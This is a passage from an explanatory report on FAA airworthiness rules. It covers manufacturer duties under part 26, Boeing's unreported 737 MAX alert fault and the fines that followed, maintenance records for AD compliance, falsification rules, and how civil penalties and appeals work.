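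Operators also kept the final responsibility under general rules. If the design approval holder no longer exists, the FAA has nobody to enforce the holder's duty against, and operators must find another company that can develop the data. If they can't find one, they may have to retire the aircraft.

### Fuel tanks and part 26

The FAA had already tried imposing a duty with a deadline on manufacturers. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, killing all 230 people on board. Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88 (SFAR 88), issued in 2001, applied to holders of type certificates for large turbine-powered airliners and to companies whose approved modifications might affect the fuel tanks.

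Each company had to review the fuel-tank system against the FAA's standards, develop any design changes it needed, and write maintenance and inspection instructions to keep ignition sources out of the tanks. It then had to submit a report for FAA approval. Type certificate holders had until 6 December 2002 and holders of supplemental certificates until 6 June 2003, with later dates for designs the FAA had not yet approved. The FAA could extend the time for design changes only if the company had finished its review, identified the changes and could justify the delay. The FAA would consider, among other factors, the company's "demonstrated aggressiveness" in doing the review.

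The programme fell behind schedule despite having separate deadlines. Operators were due to adopt the new maintenance requirements by December 2004, but the FAA found that they could not and extended the deadline to December 2008.

The FAA later made such duties permanent in part 26 of the regulations. Section 21.7 has required design approval holders to follow that part since December 2007. Lexaris' *14 CFR Part 26* lists the part's headings, which include electrical wiring, widespread fatigue damage and fuel-tank flammability. The FAA's *Part 26, Continued airworthiness and Safety Improvements* (2007) explains that the standards may require holders to perform assessments, develop design changes and revise maintenance instructions.

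The FAA's *Responsibilities and Requirements for Implementing Part 26 Safety Initiatives* (2007), an order to the agency's staff, describes how the deadlines work. The manufacturer first submits a compliance plan with a schedule, its proposed method of compliance and a way of getting approved documents to operators. If the work needs new parts, the plan must also explain how operators will get them. FAA staff monitor progress so they can step in before a deadline passes. The manufacturer's deadline comes before the operators', which leaves operators time to do their share. Operators may use data from another source if the FAA approves it.

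Many part 26 duties also apply to later design changes. Otherwise, a company could remove a safety improvement in its next modification.

### The manufacturers' objections

Boeing and Airbus opposed the new approach in their comments on the FAA's plans, and both questioned the agency's legal authority. Boeing argued that operators could get engineering support elsewhere, so the FAA would have to show in each case that a duty on manufacturers was "necessary for safety". The FAA replied that the statute gives it broad discretion over what is necessary, and that it has to ensure operators have at least one source of data.

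The FAA's practical argument was stronger. Manufacturers hold the original analyses, models and test results. On two advisory committees, one for fatigue damage and one for wiring, they had acknowledged that only they had the data to develop the required programmes. Other companies might compete to design a modification, but they would often need to license the manufacturer's data. The FAA still declined to make operators buy from the manufacturer, because that would create a monopoly.

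Boeing also blamed some past delays on unrealistic deadlines, and said making such deadlines mandatory would not solve the problem. The FAA denied that its deadlines had generally been unrealistic, but its four-year extension for fuel tanks partly supports Boeing's point. A manufacturer's deadline still helps by showing whether a programme is running late before the operators' own time has run out.

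Airbus worried that an operator might have to retire an aircraft if it could not agree with the manufacturer on a price for the data. The FAA accepted that this could happen, but described the price as a commercial matter and said that manufacturers could charge "whatever the market will bear". The policy therefore protects operators from delays in getting the data but does not limit what manufacturers charge for it.

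### The 737 MAX warning that did not work

Reporting deadlines don't help when a manufacturer decides that a fault needn't be reported. Boeing decided this in 2017 about a fault in a cockpit warning on its new 737 MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its investigation of the aircraft reconstructs what happened from company records and interviews.

The warning concerned the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measures it. If the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the words "AOA Disagree" were supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. This alert was standard on every 737 MAX. The AOA indicator, a separate dial showing the angle itself, was optional, and fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft delivered before October 2018 had it.

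The fault arose while Boeing and its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, were correcting a different one. In 2014 Boeing told Collins to make the alert depend on the optional dial, then told it not to, and Collins delivered software that followed the second instruction. In May 2015 Boeing complained that the alert could appear even when a sensor was providing no valid data. Collins fixed this by making the software show the alert only if the dial was displayed, which disabled the alert on aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the change, accepted it and closed the matter, apparently without noticing this side effect.

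Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft. It reviewed the problem internally and concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety and that a correction could wait for a software update in 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay and did not tell the FAA about the fault. The employee worked under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), through which the FAA delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers.

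Boeing did not tell airlines about it either. In October 2017 a Boeing employee wrote that pilots should have a bulletin about what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a less urgent notice to airlines, which Boeing prepared but never sent. In August 2018 Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a flight manual that still described the alert as working.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. By then Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the inoperative alert. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the crash, more than a year after finding it.

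One of the sensors on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed to set off the alert. Its false readings activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew lacked valid information because the alert was missing. The House committee argued that a working alert might have led the previous crew or the mechanics to the bad sensor the day before. This is possible but uncertain, because the previous crew had seen several other warnings, including airspeed and altitude disagreements, and the aircraft still went back into service with the same sensor.

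Boeing has maintained that the alert was only supplementary and called for no specific action by the crew. In December 2018, Boeing's safety review board again found no safety issue. Two months later, the FAA told Boeing that the agency's Corrective Action Review Board, the kind of panel that considers proposed ADs, had also found no unsafe condition.

Section 21.3 probably did not require Boeing to report the fault in 2017. Paragraph (a) did not apply, because the missing alert had not caused a listed occurrence. Paragraph (b) would have applied only if Boeing had determined that the fault could cause one. The nearest entries on the list are flight-control defects that interfere with normal control, and failures of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument. The alert was neither a flight control nor one of those instruments. One could argue that a missing warning makes a loss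 of control more likely, but Boeing had concluded otherwise, and the legal test was Boeing's own conclusion. Boeing reached it within weeks, so the difficulty with "determines" here was that it left the decision to Boeing, not that the decision took too long.

The aircraft did break another requirement, that every feature in an approved design be present and working on each aircraft built to it, whether or not safety requires the feature. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, explained this in a letter to Congress in July 2019. Boeing had therefore knowingly delivered aircraft that did not match their type certificate. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that the company had made a mistake.

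The FAA did not penalise Boeing for this. Two of the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), asked the Transport Department's inspector general to find out why, and enclosed the FAA's explanation. The agency had written that Boeing followed its approved process for reviewing the fault, classified it as "non-safety" and took no further action. It added that Boeing had informed customers who chose the alert as an option. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's findings that the alert was standard equipment and that Boeing sent airlines no notice before the crash.

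The same investigation exposed a second gap in the reporting rules. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, while federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the committee found that no rule had required it to. Section 21.3 covers products a company has manufactured, and in 2012 Boeing had not yet delivered a 737 MAX. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee concluded that the episode "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement".

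The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 gave the FAA more means of enforcement when aircraft do not conform to their approved design, according to DeFazio and Larsen. It also allowed larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work, as the FAA (2021) noted when it announced penalties against Boeing. Both changes address conduct that the 737 MAX investigation revealed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

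### Penalties on manufacturers

The FAA can fine a design approval holder or suspend or revoke its certificate. Its largest proposed fine against Boeing in the cases described here was for missing a deadline. KSL's *FAA fines Boeing $12M for fuel tank, other violations* reports that a 2008 rule gave manufacturers until 27 December 2010 to submit instructions for installing systems that fill fuel tanks with nitrogen to prevent explosions. Boeing was 301 days late for the 747 and 406 days late for the 757. The Los Angeles Times' *Aviation regulators propose $13.6 million fine against Boeing* reports that the FAA proposed a penalty of about $13.6 million in July 2012 and that 383 aircraft were affected. That is roughly $19,000 for each day of delay across the two models.

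Other manufacturers had met the deadline, according to a trade-press report, *FAA Proposes Fining Boeing $13.5 Million*. This suggests the date was achievable, although their aircraft may have been easier to adapt. Airlines still had to modify half their fleets by 2014. The FAA refused a general extension but offered to consider requests from individual airlines. Boeing's separate deadline made it liable for its own delay but did not automatically extend the airlines' deadline.

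Boeing settled the case in December 2015 and paid $12 million. The settlement also covered its weak response to a supplier's misshapen fasteners and 11 other matters, as Fortune (2015) reported. Boeing promised to improve its compliance and faced up to $24 million more over five years if it failed. The FAA later found that Boeing had missed some of its targets and that some managers had not given compliance enough priority. In February 2021, the FAA announced $5.4 million in deferred penalties, less than a quarter of the maximum. Boeing agreed to pay another $1.21 million to settle two cases over alleged pressure on, or interference with, its ODA employees.

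In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. That period included the January 2024 flight on which a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9. The agency had found hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's 737 factory and at its subcontractor Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates. To meet the company's delivery schedule, a Boeing employee had pressed an ODA colleague to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found non-compliant.

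Boeing paid the $3.1 million FAA fine in full in January 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. The public learned of the payment only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters (*Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

The $3.1 million fine was the most the law allowed the FAA to impose, yet it was less than a quarter of what the agency had proposed for the late fuel-tank instructions, probably in part because the penalty for a missed deadline can grow every day. A fine of this size is a weak deterrent for a company as large as Boeing. Closer supervision may matter more, and the FAA has kept Boeing under increased oversight since the door-plug accident.

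## How do maintenance records show that a directive was obeyed?

An aircraft that complies with an AD can look exactly like one that doesn't. When airlines corrected A320s in November 2025, they often kept the same computers and loaded older software, and an inspection that finds no cracks leaves no mark on the metal. Buyers, mechanics and FAA inspectors therefore depend heavily on maintenance records, which the owner or operator must keep.

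### What the record must contain

Section 91.417, in the eCFR's *Maintenance records*, requires the registered owner or operator to record the current status of every applicable AD, including its number, its revision date and the method of compliance. If an AD requires repeated action, the record must also include the time and date when the next action is due.

Section 91.401, as reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile, exempts aircraft on an airline-style maintenance programme from this rule. Airlines instead follow section 121.380, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, which requires them to record the status of each AD, the date and method of compliance, and when any further action is due. It doesn't mention the AD number or revision date, but an airline could hardly identify the AD without them.

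The rules don't require a single list of airworthiness directives (ADs). In a 2014 legal interpretation, the FAA said that an airline may spread the information over several records, although one record makes inspection more efficient. The airline must be able to show that its system produces sufficient and accurate data. AviationPros' *Maintenance Records* notes that people often take "current status" to mean a separate list of ADs, but that the rule doesn't require a different form from the one used for inspection and overhaul records.

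The record must cover each AD individually. Craig Easter, president of an Oklahoma company, asked the FAA about old logbooks where a mechanic had written that the aircraft complied with all ADs to date. He thought later mechanics could rely on this entry because the mechanic who wrote it had taken responsibility for every earlier AD. The FAA's *Easter Precision Design 2016 Legal Interpretation* (2016) rejected this view because section 91.417 requires information on each applicable AD. A blanket statement also leaves the next mechanic without the repair method or the date of the next inspection.

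The operator must make these records available for inspection by the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, but neither section requires the operator to send them to the FAA. The records therefore don't give the FAA a running count of how many aircraft comply with an AD. In the A320 case, the worldwide count came from Airbus.

### A sample entry

Suppose an AD requires an airline to inspect a wing fitting for cracks every 4,500 flight cycles, where one cycle is a take-off and landing. The airline last did the inspection when the aircraft had flown 38,200 cycles. Its status record, with an invented AD number, might read:

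| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AD number and revision date | AD 2024-99-01, 12 March 2024 |
| Action required | Inspect left wing fitting for cracks every 4,500 flight cycles |
| Method of compliance | Eddy-current inspection under paragraph (g) of the AD; no cracks found |
| Last done | 14 May 2026, at 38,200 cycles |
| Next due | 42,700 cycles, expected about 30 October 2028 |

An eddy-current inspection uses electric currents to find cracks in metal. The next due point is the reading at the last inspection plus the interval:

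38,200 + 4,500 = 42,700 cycles

The date is a forecast. At five flights a day, the aircraft will use up 4,500 cycles in 900 days. If the airline flies it six times a day instead, the limit is still 42,700 cycles, but the aircraft reaches it 150 days sooner. An AD may also set a calendar limit, in which case the airline has to track both.

If the AD counts each interval from the previous inspection, an early inspection makes the next one due sooner. An airline that inspects at 42,000 cycles must inspect again by 46,500, not 47,200.

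If a clerk miscopies the last inspection as 38,900 cycles, the next one will appear to be due at 43,400. The aircraft could then make 700 flights beyond the true limit, each a separate violation of part 39, while its record shows it as compliant.

Such errors can last for years. Easter's letter described a mechanic who miscalculated an aircraft's total time after someone fitted a replacement hour meter that didn't start at zero. Later mechanics then added further hours to the wrong total. The FAA lawyers replied that the regulations don't specify how to correct such a mistake, and passed the question to the agency's Flight Standards Service.

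### Who signs, and how long the records last

According to the FAA's *AC 43-9D* (2025), a guidance circular on maintenance records, the person who does the work makes the entry and the owner or operator keeps it. The owner or operator must also make sure the mechanic makes the entry.

Section 43.9, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, requires a mechanic to record a description of the work, the date it was completed, and the signature, certificate number and type of certificate of the person approving it. Nobody may approve the aircraft for return to service until this entry exists. The signature approves only the work performed, so a mechanic who signs for one airworthiness directive doesn't certify compliance with the others.

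Under section 43.11, an inspector who passes an aircraft after an annual or 100-hour inspection signs a statement that it "was determined to be in airworthy condition". If the aircraft doesn't comply with an AD, the inspector must give the owner or lessee a signed and dated list of the discrepancies. The owner or operator must keep the list until someone repairs the defects and approves the aircraft for service.

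Part 121 requires an airline's record system to store a description of the work and the identity of the individual who approved it. If an outside contractor did the work, the record must also include the name of the person who performed it.

The operator must keep the AD status for as long as it has the aircraft, then transfer it to the buyer. But it may discard the record of the work, including the mechanic's signature, after a year, or sooner if later work repeats or supersedes it. Careful owners keep the signed entries anyway, but under the rule's wording, the buyer of a 20-year-old aircraft may receive a status list that shows a previous owner's modification, but not the signed entry for it.

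CustomsMobile's *Transfer of maintenance records* gives section 91.419, the rule for sales. The seller must hand over the status records at the time of sale. Any surviving work records also pass to the buyer, who may let the seller keep physical custody of them. Under the matching rule for airlines, the buyer must still be able to produce those records for the FAA or the NTSB. The buyer chooses whether to receive the records in plain language or in an acceptable coded form.

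### How inspectors check compliance

The main routine check for most private aircraft is the annual inspection, which section 91.409 requires within the preceding 12 calendar months. An aircraft that carries people for hire, or that an instructor provides for paid lessons, generally needs an annual or 100-hour inspection within the previous 100 hours of service. The inspector must work from a checklist. To check ADs, the inspector normally compares those for that model and its equipment with the records, then examines the aircraft where the records leave doubt.

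Airlines have their own inspection programmes. If a job could endanger the aircraft when done badly, the airline must have someone who didn't do the work inspect it. Only supervisors in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule the inspector, so a production manager can't. The airline must also monitor whether its whole maintenance programme is working and correct any deficiencies, including in work it contracts out.

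The airline does these checks itself. The FAA adds its own, partly through standard questions for its inspectors. One question, which the FAA described in the 2014 interpretation, requires inspectors to compare an airline's records with section 121.380. Another concerns section 39.27, which covers conflicts between an AD and a service bulletin. When the two conflict, a mechanic who follows the bulletin exactly can still fail to comply with the AD.

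The FAA must inspect ageing airliners and review their records. Airlines must make both available and show that maintenance of the structure and other age-sensitive parts has been adequate and timely, according to the FAA's *AC 120-84 CHG 1* (2009). An older version of the rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, included AD status among the records for review. It also required the airline to notify the FAA at least 60 days before making the aircraft available. Advance notice makes a thorough inspection easier, but it also gives the airline time to put its records in order.

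An inspector can't always tell by looking at an aircraft whether a directive was obeyed. The International Federation of Airworthiness mentions a directive on Piper wing spars, the main beams inside the wings, that requires special equipment to check the bolt holes. Repeating such an inspection on every aircraft would be expensive, so an inspector may examine only a sample, as the FAA did in its 2008 audit of airlines.

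How well a sample detects a fault depends on how common the fault is. Suppose an inspector picks 10 aircraft at random from a fleet of 100, and 10 of the 100 have a faulty repair. The chance of missing all of them is 90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91, or about 33 per cent, so the inspector has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming the inspection always reveals the fault. If only one aircraft in the fleet has a faulty repair, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent. Sampling works best against mistakes an airline repeats across its fleet, such as a misread instruction, and is poor at finding one mechanic's slip.

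### When the record and the aircraft disagree

A missing record doesn't prove that an aircraft is unsafe. In the eCFR, section 39.7 concerns the aircraft's condition, not its paperwork. An owner who had the repair done but lost the records may therefore comply with part 39 while violating section 91.417.

The owner still has to convince other people that the work was done. Aviation Consumer's *AD Compliance 101* describes the seller of a light twin-engine aircraft who panicked when a pre-purchase inspection found no sign-off for an old AD. Checking whether the work had been done required substantial dismantling, and the buyer was ready to abandon the purchase. The seller blamed the maintenance shop, but the magazine pointed out that the owner was ultimately responsible.

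The FAA's *AC 43-9C* (1998), which the 2025 circular replaced, warned that insufficient or missing records may make an aircraft's airworthiness certificate invalid. It also explained how to rebuild lost records. An owner could estimate the aircraft's total flying time from the files of repair shops and mechanics, and record the estimate in a notarised statement. The status of ADs was harder to establish, because it might require a detailed inspection. If the missing entry was for a routine crack check, the owner could repeat the check, but a modification inside the wing would be much more expensive to confirm.

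A maintenance record can also be correct when the aircraft no longer complies, because an entry describes the work only as of the day the mechanic signed it. Suppose an airline installs the older software in both of an A320's affected computers and records this accurately. A year later, one computer fails and a mechanic replaces it with a spare that still has version L104. The original entry is still true, but the aircraft is again in the condition that the AD prohibits, and the operator's duty continues after the first repair.

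The mechanic has to record the replacement too, so the spare's part number may be in the file, but someone must compare it with the AD to notice the problem. A status list that shows the AD as completed could discourage people from checking. Stock controls that keep prohibited parts out of the storeroom would prevent the error more reliably than requiring another signature.

### False records

Since 3 November 2025, one set of rules in part 3 has covered false records across most of the FAA's regulations. Section 3.403, in the eCFR's *General Requirements*, prohibits fraudulent or intentionally false statements in any document that a person submits to the FAA or keeps to show compliance. It also prohibits altering documents for a fraudulent purpose and knowingly leaving out a material fact.

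The preamble to the FAA's new rule, *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), describes intentional falsification as a false statement about a material fact, made by someone who knows it is false. For fraud, the person must also intend to deceive, and someone must act in reliance on the statement. A mechanic who signs for a crack inspection without opening the panel commits intentional falsification, but one who inspects the wrong fitting by mistake and signs for it does not.

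The change closed a gap in the rules against falsifying AD records. The old section 43.12 covered records required under part 43, such as mechanics' entries. Part 91, which requires the owner's AD status record, was one of 34 parts without a falsification rule of its own. The new rule excludes part 39 but still covers AD records, because operators and mechanics keep or make them under parts 43, 91 and 121. It seems not to cover false statements in AMOC requests, which operators submit under part 39, though the federal criminal law on false statements could still apply.

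A person who falsifies a record may face a civil penalty or lose any FAA certificate they hold. *Falsification rulemaking*, by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that the certificate need not be related to the false document. A mechanic who also flies could therefore lose a pilot certificate over a false maintenance entry.

The FAA originally proposed to prohibit unintentional errors as well. Airlines, pilots and repair stations objected that this would punish innocent mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. In response, the FAA narrowed the rule. Under section 3.405, it can act on an unintentional error only against the certificate or approval to which the error was material.

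Even under the old rule, the NTSB, which hears appeals in such cases, upheld the revocation of Forest Kirst's mechanic certificate and inspection authorisation for falsely recording that an engine had been overhauled.

Serious falsification can also lead to prison. Todd Vannatta, an aircraft seller, worked with a mechanic, Mark Diblasi, who logged annual inspections he had not completed. According to JustHelicopters' *Faked inspection logbooks land an aircraft seller 33 months in prison*, Vannatta then emphasised the recent inspections in his online advertisements. An annual inspection has to cover ADs, so a false entry also gives a buyer false assurance about AD compliance. Vannatta pleaded guilty in April 2025 to conspiracy and to fraud involving aircraft parts, and a federal court in South Carolina sentenced him on 27 May 2026. JustHelicopters gives the sentence as 33 months, while AvBrief's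 *Salesman, Mechanic Sentenced for Fraudulent Aircraft Sale* gives 44. Both report that he must pay $33,279 in restitution. Diblasi received 36 months' probation, had to pay $5,100, and agreed never to work as a mechanic again.

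## What penalties does an operator face?

An operator that violates an airworthiness directive usually risks a civil penalty, a fine that the government can impose or sue for without a criminal prosecution. The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificate that allows a company to operate, or it can accept a correction and take no legal action. In every case, nobody may fly the aircraft in ordinary service until it complies, and an airline can lose more from cancelled flights than from the fine.

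### How much the FAA can fine

Section 46301 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* sets the limits. In May 2024 Congress raised the maximum for a company to $75,000 per violation. Inflation adjustments had brought the previous limit to $41,577, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024), which also gives the current figures for everyone else:

| Who violated the AD | Limit in the statute | Current limit per violation |
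|---|---|---|
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| A small business, or an individual not acting as an airman | $10,000 | $17,062 |
| A pilot, mechanic or other airman acting as one | $1,100 | $1,875 |

These amounts apply to violations since 30 December 2024, under section 13.301 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties*. Agencies normally adjust their penalties every year, but a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the inflation figure for October 2025. The White House budget office (OMB) therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts, in a memo titled *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

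Each flight in breach of an AD is a separate violation, so an airline that makes 60 such flights risks up to $4.5 million in penalties, and a private pilot risks up to $112,500 for the same number.

The FAA can impose only part of this by itself. For violations since the 2024 law, it can fine an individual up to $100,000 and a company that isn't a small business up to $1.2 million, which an airline reaches after 16 flights at the full rate. Any larger penalty must go through a federal district court. The law sets no new limit for small businesses. The old $50,000 limit covered both small businesses and individuals, so the omission looks like a drafting mistake.

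### The Kalitta case

The FAA often asks for far less than the maximum. AviationPros' *FAA Proposes $400,000 Civil Penalty Against Kalitta Air, LLC* reproduces the agency's announcement of a case against a Michigan cargo airline. The FAA alleged that Kalitta made 44 flights with a Boeing 777 freighter between 29 December 2022 and 26 January 2023 without updating the flight manual as an AD required. The proposed penalty works out at:

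$400,000 ÷ 44 flights ≈ $9,091 per flight

The maximum penalty per flight at the time was slightly below the $41,577 that applied in early 2024. At that later figure, the maximum for 44 flights would be about $1.83 million, so the FAA proposed a little over a fifth of what the law allowed. Under the current limit, the maximum for the same flights would be $3.3 million.

The FAA may have chosen the total penalty first. It proposed exactly $400,000, which for violations before May 2024 was the most it could impose on a company without going to court.

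Fairness is another reason not to multiply the maximum fine by 44. Kalitta allegedly failed to make one revision to one manual, and each flight repeated that omission. The FAA's previous enforcement order, which it replaced in 2018, had separate guidance on numerous violations resulting from one initial act or omission, including limits on the total fine. Without a limit, the fine would depend mainly on how often the aircraft flew. But reducing the fine for repeated violations also reduces an airline's incentive to find its mistakes early.

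Kalitta asked for an informal conference, where an operator can present its side to the FAA's lawyers and try to negotiate a lower penalty.

### How the FAA chooses a response

An AD case may begin when an inspector compares an aircraft with its maintenance records. Section 13.7 of the FAA's rules, reprinted by the aviation publisher ASA (2022), generally allows the agency to use an operator's required records as evidence against it. The inspector usually sends the operator a letter of investigation, which describes the apparent violation and invites a reply.

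FAA staff then decide how to respond, guided by Order 2150.3C, which the FAA (2018) issued to make enforcement more uniform. The order distinguishes compliance action, administrative action and legal enforcement. In a compliance action, the FAA and the operator agree on a correction, such as new training or better tracking of ADs. Administrative action records the violation without a fine, usually in a warning notice or a letter of correction. Legal enforcement includes fines and action against certificates. The FAA generally reserves it for deliberate or reckless conduct, serious risks, and operators that fail to correct a problem.

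The order also sets out the FAA's policy on the size of penalties. The previous version gave ranges for fines, let staff go outside them, and treated intentional violations and small businesses separately. The 2018 order gave more weight to cooperation, which can reduce the penalty, according to the National Law Review. However, an operator cannot insist on lenient treatment, because the order gives it no legal rights against the agency. In February 2026 the FAA updated the order to concentrate enforcement on drone operators who break safety rules, according to the trade association NATA's *FAA Updates Enforcement Policy, Focusing on Non-Compliant UAS Operations* (2026).

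An operator that finds its own violation may be able to avoid a fine by reporting it. The FAA's *Compliance and Enforcement Actions (CEA)* (2023), a guide for the agency's certification staff, separates problems that a company discloses from those the FAA finds. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme normally requires the company to report the violation promptly and before the agency learns of it. The violation must be inadvertent and not cast doubt on the company's fitness to hold its certificate. The company must also stop the violation immediately and make a lasting correction.

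This leniency is defensible because an airline has far more people looking at its aircraft than the FAA does, and it would search its records less eagerly if every discovery led to a fine. But the FAA must check that the airline has stopped flying the aircraft. Otherwise, an airline could disclose a violation and keep flying, and the programme would protect the conduct that the AD prohibits.

### From proposed fine to appeal

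For a fine that the FAA can impose itself, it first sends the operator a notice of the proposed amount. The operator can pay, submit evidence, ask for an informal conference or request a formal hearing. Many cases can end in a settlement, because the statute allows the government to compromise on the amount. If the parties use a consent order, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to admit the facts that give the FAA jurisdiction, give up further review, and withdraw any pending request for a hearing or appeal.

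A dispute over a can of paint shows how long the formal process can take. In January 2017 Axalta, a paint supplier, gave FedEx a can of flammable paint to send by air, and the lid came loose during the journey. Chief Judge Chagares (2025) describes what followed in *Axalta Coating Systems LLC v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The violation concerned the rules on hazardous materials, but the FAA uses the same hearing procedure for companies accused of violating ADs.

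Axalta requested a hearing on 3 March 2021, and the FAA filed its complaint six days later. An administrative law judge, a government official who hears cases without a jury, held the hearing in September 2022. The FAA called one witness, its own investigator, and submitted FedEx's report on the spill. In October the judge found two violations and fined Axalta $1,900. Axalta appealed to the FAA Administrator, and the FAA's lawyers cross-appealed, seeking $9,500. In June 2023 the Administrator left the fine at $1,900. Axalta then went to a federal appeals court, which ruled against it in July 2025, eight and a half years after the spill.

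The Administrator heads the agency that brought the case, so this appeal is less independent than one to an outside body. The appeals court provides an outside check, but it must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

Pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repairmen can instead appeal to the NTSB, and they don't have to pay the fine while the appeal is pending. The NTSB makes its own findings of fact, and it may replace the fine with the suspension or revocation of the person's certificate.

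The government sues in a district court for fines too large for the FAA to impose. If a penalty needs a formal hearing, the statute says the government must start a civil action over it within two years of the violation, unless there is good cause for starting later. This deadline could matter when a false or mistaken maintenance record hides a breach for more than two years.

### Suspending or revoking a certificate

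Under section 44709 of Title 49, the FAA can amend, suspend or revoke an airline's certificate. An airline can't lawfully carry paying passengers without one, so revocation ends that business. The airline can appeal to the NTSB, and an appeal normally puts the order on hold. But if the FAA decides that safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once, and the NTSB has 60 days to decide the appeal.

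Suspending the certificate can put pressure even on an airline that could easily afford a fine, but it affects the whole airline. An AD may ground 20 aircraft with a faulty part, while a suspension also grounds the 200 that comply. That disruption makes the threat hard to carry out against a large airline, especially over a breach it can correct in a few days. Suspension makes more sense when the violations show that the airline cannot, or will not, maintain its aircraft properly.

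The government can instead ask a federal court for an injunction, an order that prohibits particular conduct. An airline that disobeyed one would be in contempt of court. If the government seeks an injunction, any fine for the same violation must also go through the district court.

### Why grounding can cost more than the fine

The A320 software change cost about $255 in labour, and a single $75,000 fine would be nearly 300 times that. An airline that skips such a cheap job has probably overlooked it. Airlines have more incentive to skip work that needs scarce parts or several days in a hangar, because they have to cancel flights while they wait.

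Suppose each cancelled flight costs an airline $8,000, net of the fuel and other running costs it saves. If an AD grounds 20 aircraft that each fly five times a day, the airline loses $800,000 a day, so in half a day it loses as much as the FAA proposed to fine Kalitta. The loss is also immediate, whereas a fine may come years later and shrink in negotiations.

An airline that considered only money would compare the $8,000 it saves by flying with the fine it expects to pay:

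expected fine per flight = probability of being caught × fine per flight

At Kalitta's rate of $9,091, the airline would save money by flying unless its chance of being caught exceeded 88 per cent. At the maximum of $75,000, an 11 per cent chance would be enough to deter it. The rate proposed for Kalitta would therefore only weakly deter a deliberate violation, although nothing in the FAA's announcement suggests that Kalitta's was deliberate.

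Real airlines have other reasons to comply. A crash would cost far more than any fine, an airline could lose its certificate over a deliberate breach, and employees who falsified maintenance records to hide the breach could go to prison. Once the FAA has told an airline that its aircraft do not comply, the airline can no longer claim that further flights are an innocent mistake. Fines can also become large when a breach continues for thousands of flights, as it did at Southwest and American.

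The FAA's announcements of fines are a poor guide to how strictly it enforces ADs, because many concern other rules. For example, on 1 June 2026 the repair stations' association ARSA (2026) listed a proposed $336,000 penalty against the Californian company Planet Nine Private Air. The amount is close to Kalitta's, but the FAA alleged violations of international aviation rules and careless and reckless flying, not a missed AD.

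### Can the FAA still impose fines without a jury?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", broadly the types of claim that traditional law courts heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had fined a fund manager $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that the manager had a right to a jury because fines are a traditional legal remedy and the SEC's charge closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud.

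The Court left an exception for "public rights", a category of disputes that Congress may assign to an agency. It also left in place *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that allowed workplace-safety fines without a jury. The Court compared those safety standards to a detailed building code and said they had no equivalent in the common law.

Axalta relied on *Jarkesy* in its appeal. The FAA conceded that its fine was a traditional legal remedy, so the outcome depended on whether the exception applied. Chagares found that the packaging rules, which specify things like the pressure a container must withstand, were technical standards like those in *Atlas Roofing*. The FAA could therefore impose the fine itself. The court also held that Congress could let the FAA choose between its own hearing and a district court, comparing this choice to a prosecutor's decision about which offence to charge.

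The same reasoning should cover most ADs. An AD that prohibits flight with a certain version of software is at least as technical as a rule on paint cans. Axalta had argued that its case was about negligence, because liability under the hazardous-materials law depends on whether a company knew, or with reasonable care would have known, the relevant facts. Section 39.7 contains no such test, and the FAA, unlike a person suing for negligence, does not have to show that the flight harmed anyone. A federal appeals court in another circuit upheld fines on nursing homes partly because no harm had to be shown, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026).

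But the law is unsettled. Judge Bibas agreed with the result in Axalta's case because *Atlas Roofing* bound the court, and wrote separately that the precedents conflict. He thinks the Constitution's original meaning supports only a narrow exception for the kinds of disputes that officials outside the courts were already deciding when the Constitution was adopted.

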